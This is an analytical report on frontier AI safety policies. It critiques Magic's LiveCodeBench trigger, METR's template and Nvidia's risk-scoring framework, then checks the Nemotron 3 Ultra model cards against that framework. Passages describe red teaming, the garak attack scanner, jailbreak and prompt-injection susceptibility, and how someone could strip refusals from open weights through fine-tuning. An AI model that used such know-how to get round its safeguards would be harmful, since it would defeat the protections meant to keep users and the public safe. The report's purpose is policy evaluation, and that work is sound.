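These results suggest that LiveCodeBench overstates what a model can do on its own. At a low threshold that is tolerable, because the company will test a model that turns out to be harmless. A model that improves after it has been scored is more worrying. A developer can give an existing model better tools, more time or a second model to check its work, and get a much stronger agent without another training run. The LiveCodeBench score could stay at 45. Magic measures the score at the end of a training run, so its policy would not prompt a new check.

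A test of longer tasks would be a better second trigger for a company that sells coding agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has developed one, MirrorCode, with METR, according to its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. Such tests probably cost far more to run than contest problems, so LiveCodeBench still makes sense as a first screen.

### How METR's template divides the work

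The General Capability Threshold in METR's template is a list of scores in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, rather than a single coding score. The developer fills in the numbers, which should be conservatively below the best results of early 2024. A model has to stay under every score on the list.

A separate set of "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" uses inexpensive tests for each danger. ProtocolQA or a similar test covers biology, and eyeballvul or another hacking benchmark covers cyberattacks. LiveCodeBench appears only as one option for AI research, where programming skill is clearly relevant. If a model reaches any of these thresholds, the full evaluations begin, even if its other scores are low. A model like GPT-4o, which is weak at hard programming problems but good at laboratory questions, could trigger them through its biology score.

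The template would also give a company more warning than Magic's policy does. Developers forecast how much training compute their models would need to exceed the limits, so they can tell before a training run ends that a model is approaching a limit. They publish their scores with each model release and consult an outside auditor every three to six months. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", so the separate tests are sensible.

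The template leaves its most important numbers blank, and a company could set them so high that no model it can afford to train would reach them. If the company instead follows METR's advice and sets them below the best scores of early 2024, most serious new models would exceed at least one, and the cheap first stage would end almost immediately. That is probably the right outcome for a firm whose model matches the leaders of two years ago, but it removes most of the savings that make the template attractive.

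Magic could adopt the most useful part of this without rewriting its policy, by keeping LiveCodeBench as the test for AI research and adding one inexpensive test each for biology and hacking.

### What a better trigger would specify

A coding trigger would be much harder to manipulate if the company settled the details before it trained the model. Magic's could read:

> We will test each model on the code-writing problems in LiveCodeBench release_v6 dated August 2024 to April 2025, counting every problem equally. The model may run its code and correct each program once after a failure. We will use ten attempts per problem and report the average. If a model reaches 40 percent, we will start preparing dangerous capability evaluations. If it reaches 50 percent, we will halt development until those evaluations are ready. We will repeat the test every three months and whenever effective compute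 has grown fourfold.

The clause names both a version and a window because people use the same label for different sets of problems. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* report uses "LiveCodeBench v6" to mean 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025, less than half the size of the full release. A fixed window also lets a company compare its models over time. Newer models may have been trained on the problems, but this would raise their scores and so trigger the safety tests earlier.

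The clause should include tools because attackers will use them. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a harder test with a similar name, found that without external tools, the best model solved 53 percent of medium problems and none of the hard ones. It attributed much of models' high performance to tools and precise coding rather than to better reasoning. If a company tests a model without tools but sells it with them, the score does not measure what the product can do.

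The company has to measure the effect of a second attempt because it can't safely estimate it. Jain and colleagues found that one correction raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on medium problems from 24.5 to 36.9 percent, but raised Google's Gemini Pro only from 8.5 to 9.4 percent. Adding the same few points to every model's score would therefore greatly understate the effect for some models and overstate it for others.

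The ten points between 40 and 50 are the safety margin, well above the 1.5 points that the choice of problems might explain. The margin also gives the company time to build its evaluations. The best scores in the table rose by about 24 points between mid-2024 and May 2025, so at that pace ten points would allow four or five months. A single large training run could still take a model from below 40 to above 50, so it would be useful to add a forecast or a test partway through the run.

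Several of the policies that METR compares set intervals between tests. Anthropic considers a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and Microsoft repeats its lighter assessment at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Three months seems better for a test this cheap. Kimi's score rose from 85.0 to 89.6 between January and April 2026, and a company that checked only twice a year could have missed the later release.

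## How Nvidia scores the risk of a model

Nvidia gives each AI product a level from 1 to 5, based on what the product does, where customers will use it and how independently it acts. It then scores the product's individual hazards from 1 to 64. It has no equivalent of Magic's 50 percent mark. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes both steps. It states that Nvidia is not currently developing any frontier models but can use the same method to spot emerging abilities in its "advanced AI models".

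The method comes from ordinary product safety. Besides language models, Nvidia supplies AI for robots and automated vehicles, where engineers are used to rating faults. Simkin and colleagues think it is harder to extend such methods to other concerns, such as discrimination, so that engineers can compare all the risks directly. The resulting method is better at rating the risk of a faulty camera than the risk of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

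### First publication and later versions

The document has no publication date, but Nvidia probably published it in late February or March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris deadline. METR still listed Nvidia as a signatory without a framework after adding a draft from the AI company xAI with the date 20 February 2025 in its file name. In March, METR's comparison of frameworks linked to Nvidia's document.

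The current version applies from August 2025. METR credited Nvidia with three of its nine common elements in March and five in December, adding accountability and conditions for halting development. Nvidia may have strengthened the text in between, or METR may have read the same passages more generously. Nvidia promised to review and update the framework regularly, but as of October 2026 no later version appears to be public.

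### A level from 1 to 5

An engineer does the preliminary risk assessment while the product is still in design. The product gets a level on each of three criteria, and its overall level is the highest of the three. The entries below are examples, and Nvidia says its own list is incomplete.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Defence and security | (no entry) |
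| Capabilities | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, machine translation | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Many undefined capabilities |
| Autonomy | Only answers requests | Agent that behaves predictably | Agent whose behaviour can vary | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval |
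| Oversight | Engineers record test results | Engineers record test results | Engineers record safeguards and test results, with periodic review | Business unit leader approves a detailed assessment | Independent committee approves a detailed assessment |

A program that recognises objects on shop shelves and only reports what it detects is at level 1 on every criterion. The same program used to track surgical instruments in an operating theatre is at level 3, because healthcare is a level 3 use. If its maker later sold it for defence, it would move to level 4, and the head of the business unit would have to approve the new version before it went on sale.

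The head of a business unit is a strange choice of approver, because they presumably also want to sell the product. Level 5 is better protected, but Nvidia's example of an independent committee is its own AI ethics committee, so "independent" seems to mean independent of the product team, not of the company.

The criteria also rank some products oddly. A program that monitors a shop entrance reaches level 5 if it acts without anyone's approval, and would then have to go to the same committee as a frontier model. A model that designs molecules for medical research stays at level 3, so nobody above the engineers has to approve it. Yet a tool that can find new medicines may also be able to find new poisons. G42, in its framework as quoted by METR, calls it critical to develop safeguards for biological design tools, even though there is little research on how to test them.

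Safeguards do not lower the risk level. The part of an automated vehicle that perceives the road stays at level 3 even if it never makes a mistake. This is a good rule, because it stops a team from avoiding scrutiny by claiming that its safeguards work. A team can still move a product from level 5 to level 4 by testing it under a defined set of conditions and then using technical controls to keep it within them. That could work for a robot or an online service, but it would do little for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the restriction.

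Simkin and colleagues admit that such a simple method has known reliability problems, but they believe the three criteria are a better proxy for risk than training compute thresholds. This is reasonable, because training compute doesn't show whether a model will recommend films or steer a vehicle. But the company decides how to describe a model's intended use, so that criterion is less fixed than compute. "No intended industry" counts as level 1, although a model that anyone may use for anything is harder to assess than one built for farms.

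None of the three criteria measures how capable the model is. A weak chatbot and an excellent one built for the same purpose would get the same risk level. Nvidia could have added a compute threshold or a benchmark score to identify the strongest models.

### What Nvidia means by a frontier model

Nvidia's framework defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The Seoul commitments also include models that only match the most advanced ones, since they apply to models that "match or exceed" them.

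Read literally, this definition excludes almost every model. An Nvidia model that only matched the best in the world would not be a frontier model. Even a record-breaking model would stop qualifying once it was finished, because it would then be one of the existing models it had to exceed.

Nvidia's statement that it has no frontier models in development therefore reveals little about how capable its next model will be. A company could truthfully say the same while spending billions to catch up with OpenAI. Nvidia may not have intended this, and could fix it by copying the Seoul wording.

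The framework also has a second, much broader definition of a frontier model. Simkin and colleagues equate frontier models with level 5, which a model reaches if it has "a wide variety of undefined capabilities" or a high degree of autonomy. An ordinary general-purpose assistant could meet this description even if it were years behind the leading models. This is the better rule because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model.

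But the table makes it hard to tell where such an assistant belongs. Suppose a company releases a general language model for download and names no industry. The model only answers requests, so it gets level 1 for both use and autonomy. Its capability could count as "text generation" (level 2), a wide variety of distinct capabilities (level 4) or a wide variety of undefined ones (level 5). At level 2, the engineers write down their test results and release the model. At level 5, a committee has to approve a full assessment before release. All three levels are defensible, and Nvidia's choice among them largely determines how much the framework requires.

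### A score from 1 to 64

The detailed risk assessment looks at particular hazards. The team describes the product and the conditions in which it should work, identifies what could go wrong, scores each hazard, chooses safeguards and scores the hazard again. For well-understood products, it can draw on a collection of known hazards that Nvidia compiled partly from public databases of AI incidents. The score is:

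Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first factor represents likelihood, the second severity and the third how hard the hazard is to observe.

| Factor | Part | Possible ratings and points |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Severity | Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
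| Severity | Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Observability | Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Observability | Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localised 0.5 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Two invented hazards illustrate the scoring. In the first, a model very occasionally gives someone real help with a weapon. The harm is permanent and develops rapidly, and the failure is random and hard to detect. In the second, a model often gets facts wrong. Each error takes effect instantly, but the problem is intermittent. The errors are hard to detect and spread evenly across topics.

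| | Rare help with a weapon | Frequent factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 | 4 |
| Duration + speed of onset | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Detectability + predictability | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Score | 9 | 24 |

Under this method, the factual errors count as more than twice as serious as the weapon, because the formula doesn't measure how many people a hazard harms or how badly. Severity covers only how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives, so a permanent scar and a thousand deaths can get the same severity rating. The "localised" rating comes closest to measuring extent, but it is part of predictability and describes where failures occur.

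A hazard with a very low probability can never score more than 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, whatever its consequences. The frequency scale favors rare hazards, because the most common hazard gets only four times as many points as the rarest, while a chatbot might make a factual error a million times as often as it helps with a weapon. Helping with a weapon still scores lower, because the formula doesn't account for the large number of deaths that could offset its rarity.

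The score also measures the effect of safeguards poorly. If a filter made the weapon help a thousand times rarer still, its frequency would stay at 1 and its score at 9. A filter that only reduced the factual errors from high to medium probability would lower their score from 24 to 18, so a team that wanted to show progress would work on the errors. The weapon's score would fall to 7.5 if it were a disease that spread slowly over months, because its onset would count as gradual, even though a slow start could make an outbreak harder to notice and contain.

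Adding a factor for the severity of harm would help a lot. If Nvidia multiplied each score by a number from 1, for an inconvenience, to 4, for mass casualties, the weapon would score 36 and the factual errors 24.

Simkin and colleagues write that the exact size of each risk "does not provide much insight", because people perceive risk differently, and that comparing risks across models and types is far more valuable. But the formula gets such comparisons wrong. A sensible committee would presumably ignore the ranking and worry about the weapon first, in which case the formula hasn't helped it.

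The method is more reasonable for the products Nvidia has made for years. A hidden fault in a warehouse robot's software that occurs suddenly and at random deserves a high score, and the number of people nearby doesn't vary much. The formula also helps engineers think about safeguards, because they have to state which part of the risk each one reduces. For example, rate limits slow the onset, a watermark hidden in the output makes misuse easier to detect, and incident procedures and regular safety drills limit how long the harm lasts.

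### A sample score that the table cannot produce

Simkin and colleagues include a short worked example in which a hostile prompt makes a model produce disinformation. They score this hazard at 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards, but do not give the individual ratings behind these scores.

No combination of scores in Nvidia's table gives the 49 in its example. Severity and observability can each be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, and frequency can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The highest possible product is 64 and the next highest is 48. The 49 may be a mistake for 48, or may come from an earlier version of the table. One point makes no practical difference, but the error suggests that nobody checked the example against the method.

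The example lists three safeguards that lower the score to 5: blocking toxic prompts, which reduces likelihood; rate limiting, which slows the onset; and a hidden watermark, which improves detection. If the score starts at 48, they can lower it that far only if the frequency drops from high to very low. The prompt filter would have to achieve that drop alone. This is a lot to expect, because someone who wants disinformation can politely ask for a persuasive article about something false without writing anything toxic.

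All three safeguards also depend on whoever runs the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filter, the rate limit and the watermark, which would return the hazard to its original score. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a downloadable model offers fewer opportunities to reduce risk, but they don't score one separately in their example.

### Four hazards and the tests for them

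Nvidia names four hazards for frontier models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The list omits automated AI research, which METR counts among the three most common threat models and which is central to Magic's policy. Large-scale discrimination is an unusual inclusion. It is a real harm, but it requires different tests and safeguards from a weapon, and it is hard to imagine a company abandoning a model because of it.

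Nvidia doesn't state what level of ability would be too dangerous for any of the four. Instead, it proposes a list of public benchmarks, several of which would need changes before they could be used.

| Benchmark | What Nvidia would use it for | Usable as it stands? |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, FEVER, GLUE | False or misleading content | Yes, according to Nvidia |
| BBQ, BOLD | Biased language | Yes |
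| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Yes, as a proxy |
| AILuminate | Robustness, fairness and resistance to hostile inputs | Yes |
| MBPP | Malicious code | No, it tests ordinary programming |
| MoleculeNet | Toxic compounds | No, Nvidia would have to repurpose it |
| ARC | Abilities beyond those intended | No, Nvidia would have to adapt it |

The ready-made tests mostly cover the less extreme hazards. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks. Even the tests for misleading content are poorly suited to measuring manipulation. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but a model could answer every question correctly and still write excellent propaganda when asked, and more accurate knowledge might even help it do so.

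WMDP is the most relevant benchmark on the list, because its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is useful for weapons and cyberattacks. But METR reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 82.2 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Almost any new general-purpose model would probably score about as well, so the result would mean little unless Nvidia said in advance what score would worry it. Nvidia names no such score for any of the benchmarks.

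During development, Nvidia might accept 50 percent confidence in a test result, which is enough to see a trend, and then require 95 to 99 percent for the figures in a model card. The lower level saves computing power while a model is still changing from week to week. But high confidence in a result doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, being 99 percent sure of a model's score on beginners' programming exercises doesn't tell a company whether the model can write a computer virus.

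Human testers are meant to cover what the benchmarks miss. In red teaming, experts act as attackers and try to make the model produce harmful or forbidden output. They also attack each protective filter separately to find its weak points. Red teaming is probably the framework's best route to a real dangerous capability evaluation, since a skilled biologist could ask much harder questions than those in WMDP. But Nvidia doesn't say which experts it would use, how long they would have or what finding would stop a release.

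### garak and NeMo Guardrails

Nvidia uses garak, an open-source scanner that it runs and supports, to decide where the red team should look. Garak tries a large collection of known attacks on a model and reports which ones succeed. Volunteers add new attacks, and a team can repeat the scan whenever the model changes. Nvidia describes garak as a "highest-priority assessment" before release, which makes it the most definite test in the document.

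A clean scan shows that a model resists known attacks, but not what it could do if an attack succeeded. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't need to trick the model, because they can retrain it until it stops refusing. For an open-weight developer, measuring the model's capabilities without refusals is therefore more important than measuring its resistance to attacks. METR found no commitment in Nvidia's framework to elicit those capabilities.

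NeMo Guardrails, another open-source tool from Nvidia, adds checks around a model while people use it. It can reject or rewrite a user's request before the model sees it, control which documents and tools the model may use, and block or edit the answer. Using several layers of checks gives some protection if one fails. Nvidia's Cosmos video-generation model, for instance, screens each request with a list of banned words and a trained classifier, then examines the finished video and blurs any faces.

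Nvidia gives these tools away, which is useful because a small company can add protection it could not have built itself. But using them is optional, even inside Nvidia. Simkin and colleagues write that with so many different models it would be infeasible to prescribe particular safeguards, so engineering teams choose their own and riskier products get more oversight. That is understandable for a company that makes everything from shop cameras to chatbots, but Nvidia could still have prescribed a few safeguards for the handful of models at level 5.

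Filtering the training data is one safeguard that remains after someone downloads a model, because a model can't easily provide dangerous information it wasn't trained on. Nvidia removes examples that could make misuse more likely, and the example it gives is known images of child sexual abuse. It could also filter out detailed virology, though it doesn't say that it does.

### Restricting the weights and pausing development

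If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia "will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and put rigorous security in place. This is one of the few firm promises in the document. It takes effect earlier than Magic's because Nvidia would act on general ability without waiting for evidence of a specific danger. However, Nvidia defines "frontier" narrowly, which weakens the promise.

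Nvidia would also limit how much customers can retrain frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its service for adapting models, because retraining can teach a model dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. This helps only if customers have to use that service. Once Nvidia has released a model's weights, customers can retrain it with other software.

Nvidia addresses pausing development in a single phrase, describing its approach as early detection of risks "coupled with mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR counts this as a condition for halting development, but Nvidia does not explain what the mechanisms are, who would use them or what test result would make a pause necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found similar vagueness at most companies, which use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like a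 pause and leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

Nvidia writes that separate risk management teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launch decisions. It also interviews engineers about early warning signs that formal tests might miss. If the teams do have this authority, they could stop a dangerous release even though no rule requires them to. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever tried.

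For a model already in use, Nvidia could warn other developers through its security bulletin, return to an earlier version or, as a last resort, consider withdrawing and deleting the model. With an open-weight model, it could take down only its own copy.

### The five checks

The framework partly passes the check on scope. It covers every kind of AI product Nvidia makes, including downloadable model files, so it applies to Nemotron today. That is more than the Seoul definition would require. But its strongest promises cover only frontier models, which Nvidia says it isn't building. The framework also doesn't cover the chips Nvidia sells and mentions them only as a way to run tests faster.

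Nvidia's framework lacks a clear trigger for its stricter risk levels. Every product gets a preliminary assessment during design, but no measurement automatically places a model in those levels. Nvidia repeats an assessment when "pre-defined thresholds" are met, such as when a technology matures or a component changes significantly. Two engineers could easily disagree about whether either had happened. Nvidia could remove most of the doubt by starting any general-purpose language model above a stated amount of training compute at level 5.

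Nvidia's testing plans also fail, though they are more developed than Magic's. Nvidia has named its hazards, some of its benchmarks and a scanner it already uses, but it hasn't said what result would be bad or promised to test a model with its refusals removed. Promising that test would be more valuable than defining a bad result, because Nvidia publishes its models' weights.

A bad result has weak consequences because Nvidia compares the residual risk with the risk before safeguards, whereas the Seoul commitments require a comparison with a threshold. A hazard score that falls from 64 to 32 has halved, but 32 might still be far too high. Simkin and colleagues write that a product's level is "correlated to the maximum permissible harm", yet they give no maximum for any level. The need for the committee's approval at level 5 is a real barrier to release, though METR does not count this as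 a condition on deployment in its categories. But the committee could approve a hazard that scored 64 without breaking any rule in the document.

Nvidia makes a better promise about sharing evidence than Magic, which reports only to its own board. Simkin and colleagues write that all relevant data from the risk evaluation goes into Nvidia's model cards, which anyone can read. If Nvidia kept this promise, a Nemotron card would show the model's risk level from 1 to 5, the score of each hazard and the residual risk after safeguards.

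## Checking Nvidia's Nemotron releases against its framework

The main model card that Nvidia (2026) published for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest and most capable language model, gives no risk level, hazard scores or estimate of residual risk, although Nvidia promised to report such data there. The card refers readers to separate subcards on safety, bias, privacy and explainability. Nvidia discloses a serious weakness in the explainability subcard, but neither it nor the main card shows that anyone assessed Ultra as the framework requires.

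### The Nemotron family

Nemotron's main language models come in four tiers. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, an overview from August 2026, gives their sizes and licences.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Nvidia Nemotron Open Model License |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Nvidia Nemotron Open Model License |
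| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |

All four use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Ultra therefore takes much less computation to run than its size suggests. The family also includes smaller models that read documents, recognise speech or filter harmful content.

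Nvidia trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). About half of the text in the first phase came from web pages, including many that other AI models had rewritten, and 14 percent was code. Nvidia then trained the model to follow instructions and use tools. In the last stage, it used more than ten specialised versions of the model as teachers, each grading Ultra's output in its own field.

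Nvidia released the finished Ultra model for download, along with the base model, which has had no training in following instructions or refusing requests, and the model that graded Ultra's answers during training. It also published the training recipes, the practice environments and much of the data. Few large developers give outside researchers this much to work with.

Ultra is a strong open-weight model, though not the strongest. In Nvidia's own tests, it scored 56.4 percent on Terminal Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, scored 67.2 and 59.3 percent. Ultra earned 570 of 600 points on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, slightly behind Kimi and far ahead of GLM. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra first among open-weight models from American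 developers but below DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*.

Nvidia's public case for giving these models away is that they save companies money. An agent that works for hours makes thousands of calls to a model, most of them routine, so a company can save a lot by running a cheap model itself. Nvidia presumably also expects to sell more chips. It optimises the models for its own hardware, and the smallest setup it lists for Ultra is four of its newer chips or eight H100s. A company that sells access to models loses a customer when somebody downloads one for free, but Nvidia can still sell that person the hardware. It therefore has a commercial reason to spread Nemotron as widely as possible, and a strict safety framework would limit that.

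### Ultra's place on the five levels

Ultra belongs at level 5, the framework's highest risk level. Its model card describes a "general purpose reasoning and chat model" for agents, chatbots and "other AI-powered applications", which fits the level 5 entry, a wide variety of undefined capabilities, better than any lower one. Nvidia names no industry for Ultra, which counts as level 1 for intended use, but the highest rating among the three criteria sets the overall level.

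Ultra's autonomy puts it at the same level. Nvidia calls the model ideal for "long-running autonomous agentic tasks" in the technical report, and the model card includes instructions for connecting it to a coding agent. Whoever installs the agent decides whether it must ask for approval before acting.

Simkin and colleagues say frontier models are hard to assess because people use them in open-ended conditions. A model that anyone can download for any purpose is hard to assess for the same reason, whether or not it is at the frontier. This counts against placing Ultra at level 4, which covers a wide variety of *distinct* capabilities, although someone at Nvidia could argue for that level because the company trained Ultra in particular skills such as coding, search and office work.

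The choice of level determines whether the head of the business unit (level 4) or a committee (level 5) approves the release. Either way, a detailed risk assessment should exist, and the card should include the relevant data.

### What the cards contain

The table compares Ultra's documents with *Safety & Security*, the safety subcard of Llama Nemotron Ultra 253B, an earlier model that Nvidia built on Meta's Llama.

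| Item | Nemotron 3 Ultra: main card and explainability subcard | Llama Nemotron Ultra 253B: safety subcard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level from 1 to 5 | Absent | Absent |
| Test of biological, chemical or cyber capability | Absent | Absent |
| Result from garak or a red team | Absent | Absent |
| Approver | Absent, though Nvidia answers "Yes" on meeting its quality standards | Absent |
| Tests for unequal treatment | Lists the groups covered, without results | Absent |
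| Known weaknesses | Jailbreaking and prompt injection | Refers to another subcard |
| Limits on use | The licence, and advice against removing guardrails | Licences from Nvidia and Meta |

Nvidia may report more in Ultra's own safety subcard, although the format doesn't prompt it to. The subcard for the 253B version covers the model's applications, any life-critical uses, restrictions on use and access to the data. In the subcard for the Nemotron 3 Nano base model, Nvidia adds that it used a guard model to exclude potentially harmful data from training, which is useful to know but isn't a test of what the model can do.

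In the explainability subcard, Nvidia describes a serious weakness in Ultra. Nvidia trained the model to follow instructions closely, which makes it more susceptible to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks it into breaking its rules, and to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of it. Nvidia warns that without good security controls, an attacker could run programs on the computer of someone who uses Ultra as an agent.

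This is a helpful warning, but it has no numbers. A customer can't tell whether one attack in ten succeeds or one in a thousand, or whether Ultra is worse than Super. Garak, which Nvidia's framework makes a priority before release, measures how often attacks succeed. Nvidia has reported using garak on other models, so it could presumably publish Ultra's results without much extra work.

The subcard's answer on quality standards is even less informative, since it doesn't identify the standards or who checked them. The subcard also describes the intended users as people who work with "image content", although Ultra accepts only text. Nvidia may have copied the entry from another model. This small mistake makes the "Yes" on the same page a little harder to rely on.

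### Tests of usefulness and tests of danger

The benchmarks in the main card measure how useful Ultra is for software repair, customer service tasks, science questions and long documents. They include none of the tests that the framework proposes for dangerous or harmful behaviour, such as WMDP, a quiz on knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.

The technical report includes results for two of the tests proposed in the framework, but Nvidia used them as ordinary measures of ability and ran the standard versions, not the adapted ones the framework calls for. The base model scored 86.0 percent on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 97.4 percent on the ARC science questions.

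Nvidia also used training questions from ARC, MBPP, TruthfulQA, GLUE and many other public tests as starting points for synthetic training data. It writes in the technical report that it kept the held-out test questions out of its large question-and-answer sets. Using the training questions is not dishonest, but a model trained on thousands of questions in the style of TruthfulQA could do well on that test without being any more truthful elsewhere, so Nvidia would need tests it hasn't used this way to learn much about Ultra.

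Chemistry seems the most obvious area to check first. Ultra's later training used several specialised chemistry sets, including questions based on ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and its earlier training included biology papers. This is ordinary science, and nothing in the card suggests that Nvidia taught Ultra to make weapons. METR's stricter rule for models with special chemical or biological training might not apply, because chemistry is only a small part of Ultra's training, but it would be reasonable to check whether the chemistry training also made the model better at designing toxic compounds.

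Nvidia did train Ultra to behave safely. The technical report describes about 135,000 examples of safe responses in seven languages, and one of the specialised teacher models covered agent safety. This training affects how Ultra responds to dangerous requests, but it doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model.

### Ultra's training compute

The usual estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Ultra this gives:

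6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is two thirds of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that California's Senate Bill 53 uses to define a frontier model. The figure counts only active parameters, because most of Ultra's 550 billion parameters are not used for any given token. Counting all of them would give a figure ten times as high, well above the EU threshold.

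The estimate leaves out some computing. Nvidia used roughly 100 billion more tokens to teach Ultra to handle long documents and to do the first round of fine-tuning, which adds only about half a percent. The computing used for reinforcement learning and the specialised teacher models is harder to estimate. Nvidia also discarded some work when training became unstable at around 8 trillion tokens and again at around 16 trillion. Together, these omissions would have to equal about 10 trillion tokens of ordinary training to bring the total to 10²⁵.

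Ultra might have come closer to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if training had gone smoothly. Nvidia never found the cause of the second instability and decided to shorten the run to 20 trillion tokens. A model of that size would have crossed the threshold after about 30 trillion.

Simkin and colleagues consider their three criteria a better guide to risk than compute, and Ultra partly supports this view. If Nvidia had started level 5 at 10²⁵ FLOP, Ultra, its most capable model, would have fallen below the threshold. But a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, would have put Ultra in level 5 without any dispute over what "undefined capabilities" means.

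### Whether Nvidia still has no frontier models in development

Nvidia's August 2025 statement that it had no frontier models under development may well have been accurate at the time, since the card dates Ultra's development from December 2025 to April 2026.

Taken literally, Nvidia's definition of a frontier model probably still excludes Nemotron 3 Ultra, which doesn't exceed the most advanced models. The broader Seoul definition wouldn't cover Ultra either, since even some open-weight models rank higher. Magic's unverified comparison on mathematics problems also suggests a large gap between Nemotron 3 and the leading models.

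But Nvidia uses the word "frontier" more broadly when describing Ultra to customers. The card calls Ultra "frontier-scale", and the August overview lists "frontier reasoning" as its purpose. The framework also equates frontier models with level 5, where Ultra belongs. The framework could therefore leave a reader believing that Nvidia builds nothing powerful enough to need its strictest review, even though the card describes a model that the review seems to have been written for.

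The card lists a model called "Nemotron 5.5" as the source of some of Ultra's mathematics data, but that model is missing from the August list of the family. The name may be a typing error, because the same table lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the source of other data. If it is an unreleased Nvidia model, the company should say how it compares with frontier models.

Ultra needs a risk assessment in any case, because the framework's preliminary assessment applies to every AI product. Nvidia should still update the sentence, perhaps replacing it with a list of its current general-purpose models and the level it has given each. The list would take about half a page.

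### Restrictions that end with the download

Under the framework, technical limits on use can lower a model from level 5 to level 4. This can work for a model on Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia runs Ultra as an online service, which handled 52 million calls in 30 days, and there it can limit requests, block users and withdraw the model. It has none of these controls over copies of the weights that people have downloaded.

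Some of the proposed restrictions would also remove what makes Ultra attractive. Simkin and colleagues suggest limiting long tasks, function calls and web browsing to make a model's behaviour more predictable, but Nvidia trained Ultra to do all three well. Simkin and colleagues also suggest giving a small audience access first and widening it as the company learns about the risks. Nvidia instead released Ultra on 4 June 2026 on both its own site and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

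The base model is an easy starting point for someone who wants Ultra without its refusals, because it was never trained to refuse. They could train it to follow instructions with Nvidia's published recipes and data, leaving out the safety examples. Nvidia's first round of fine-tuning used about 70 billion tokens, or roughly a third of one percent of the compute for the original training. Retraining the finished model to stop refusing would probably take far less, since it already has the skills that fine-tuning teaches.

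Even if Nvidia treated Ultra as a frontier model, its promised limits on retraining in NeMo Customizer would have little effect, because the company also supplies free software for retraining Nemotron outside that service. It advertises "full customization" as a feature.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Ultra needs eight H100s, which cost more than most individuals could pay. Anyone can rent them by the hour, though, so the cost would deter a casual misuser much more than an organised criminal group. The smaller Lightning model runs on a single H100.

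Since an open-weight release can't be undone, it should pass a stricter test than an online service. Nvidia would need to measure what Ultra can do with its refusals removed, and leave a margin for later improvements. Nvidia had to make the right decision about Ultra in June 2026, but people may run the same weights in 2028 with much better agent software. The owner of an online model could retest it at that point and withdraw it if the results were bad.

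### Openness and guardrails as a defence

Nvidia responds that open models are easier for others to examine and that it supplies tools to make them safer. It publishes weights and training data partly so that outsiders can evaluate them, and shares the recipes for its own benchmark tests.

Ultra's public weights let independent researchers retrain it to stop refusing and then measure its abilities, which they usually can't do with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. They could fill most of the gaps in Nvidia's model card, but their findings would come after release. If a university found in October that Ultra can help someone make a poison, the weights would already have been public for four months. Nvidia could get most of the benefit of outside testing by giving a few teams the weights some weeks before release and publishing what they find.

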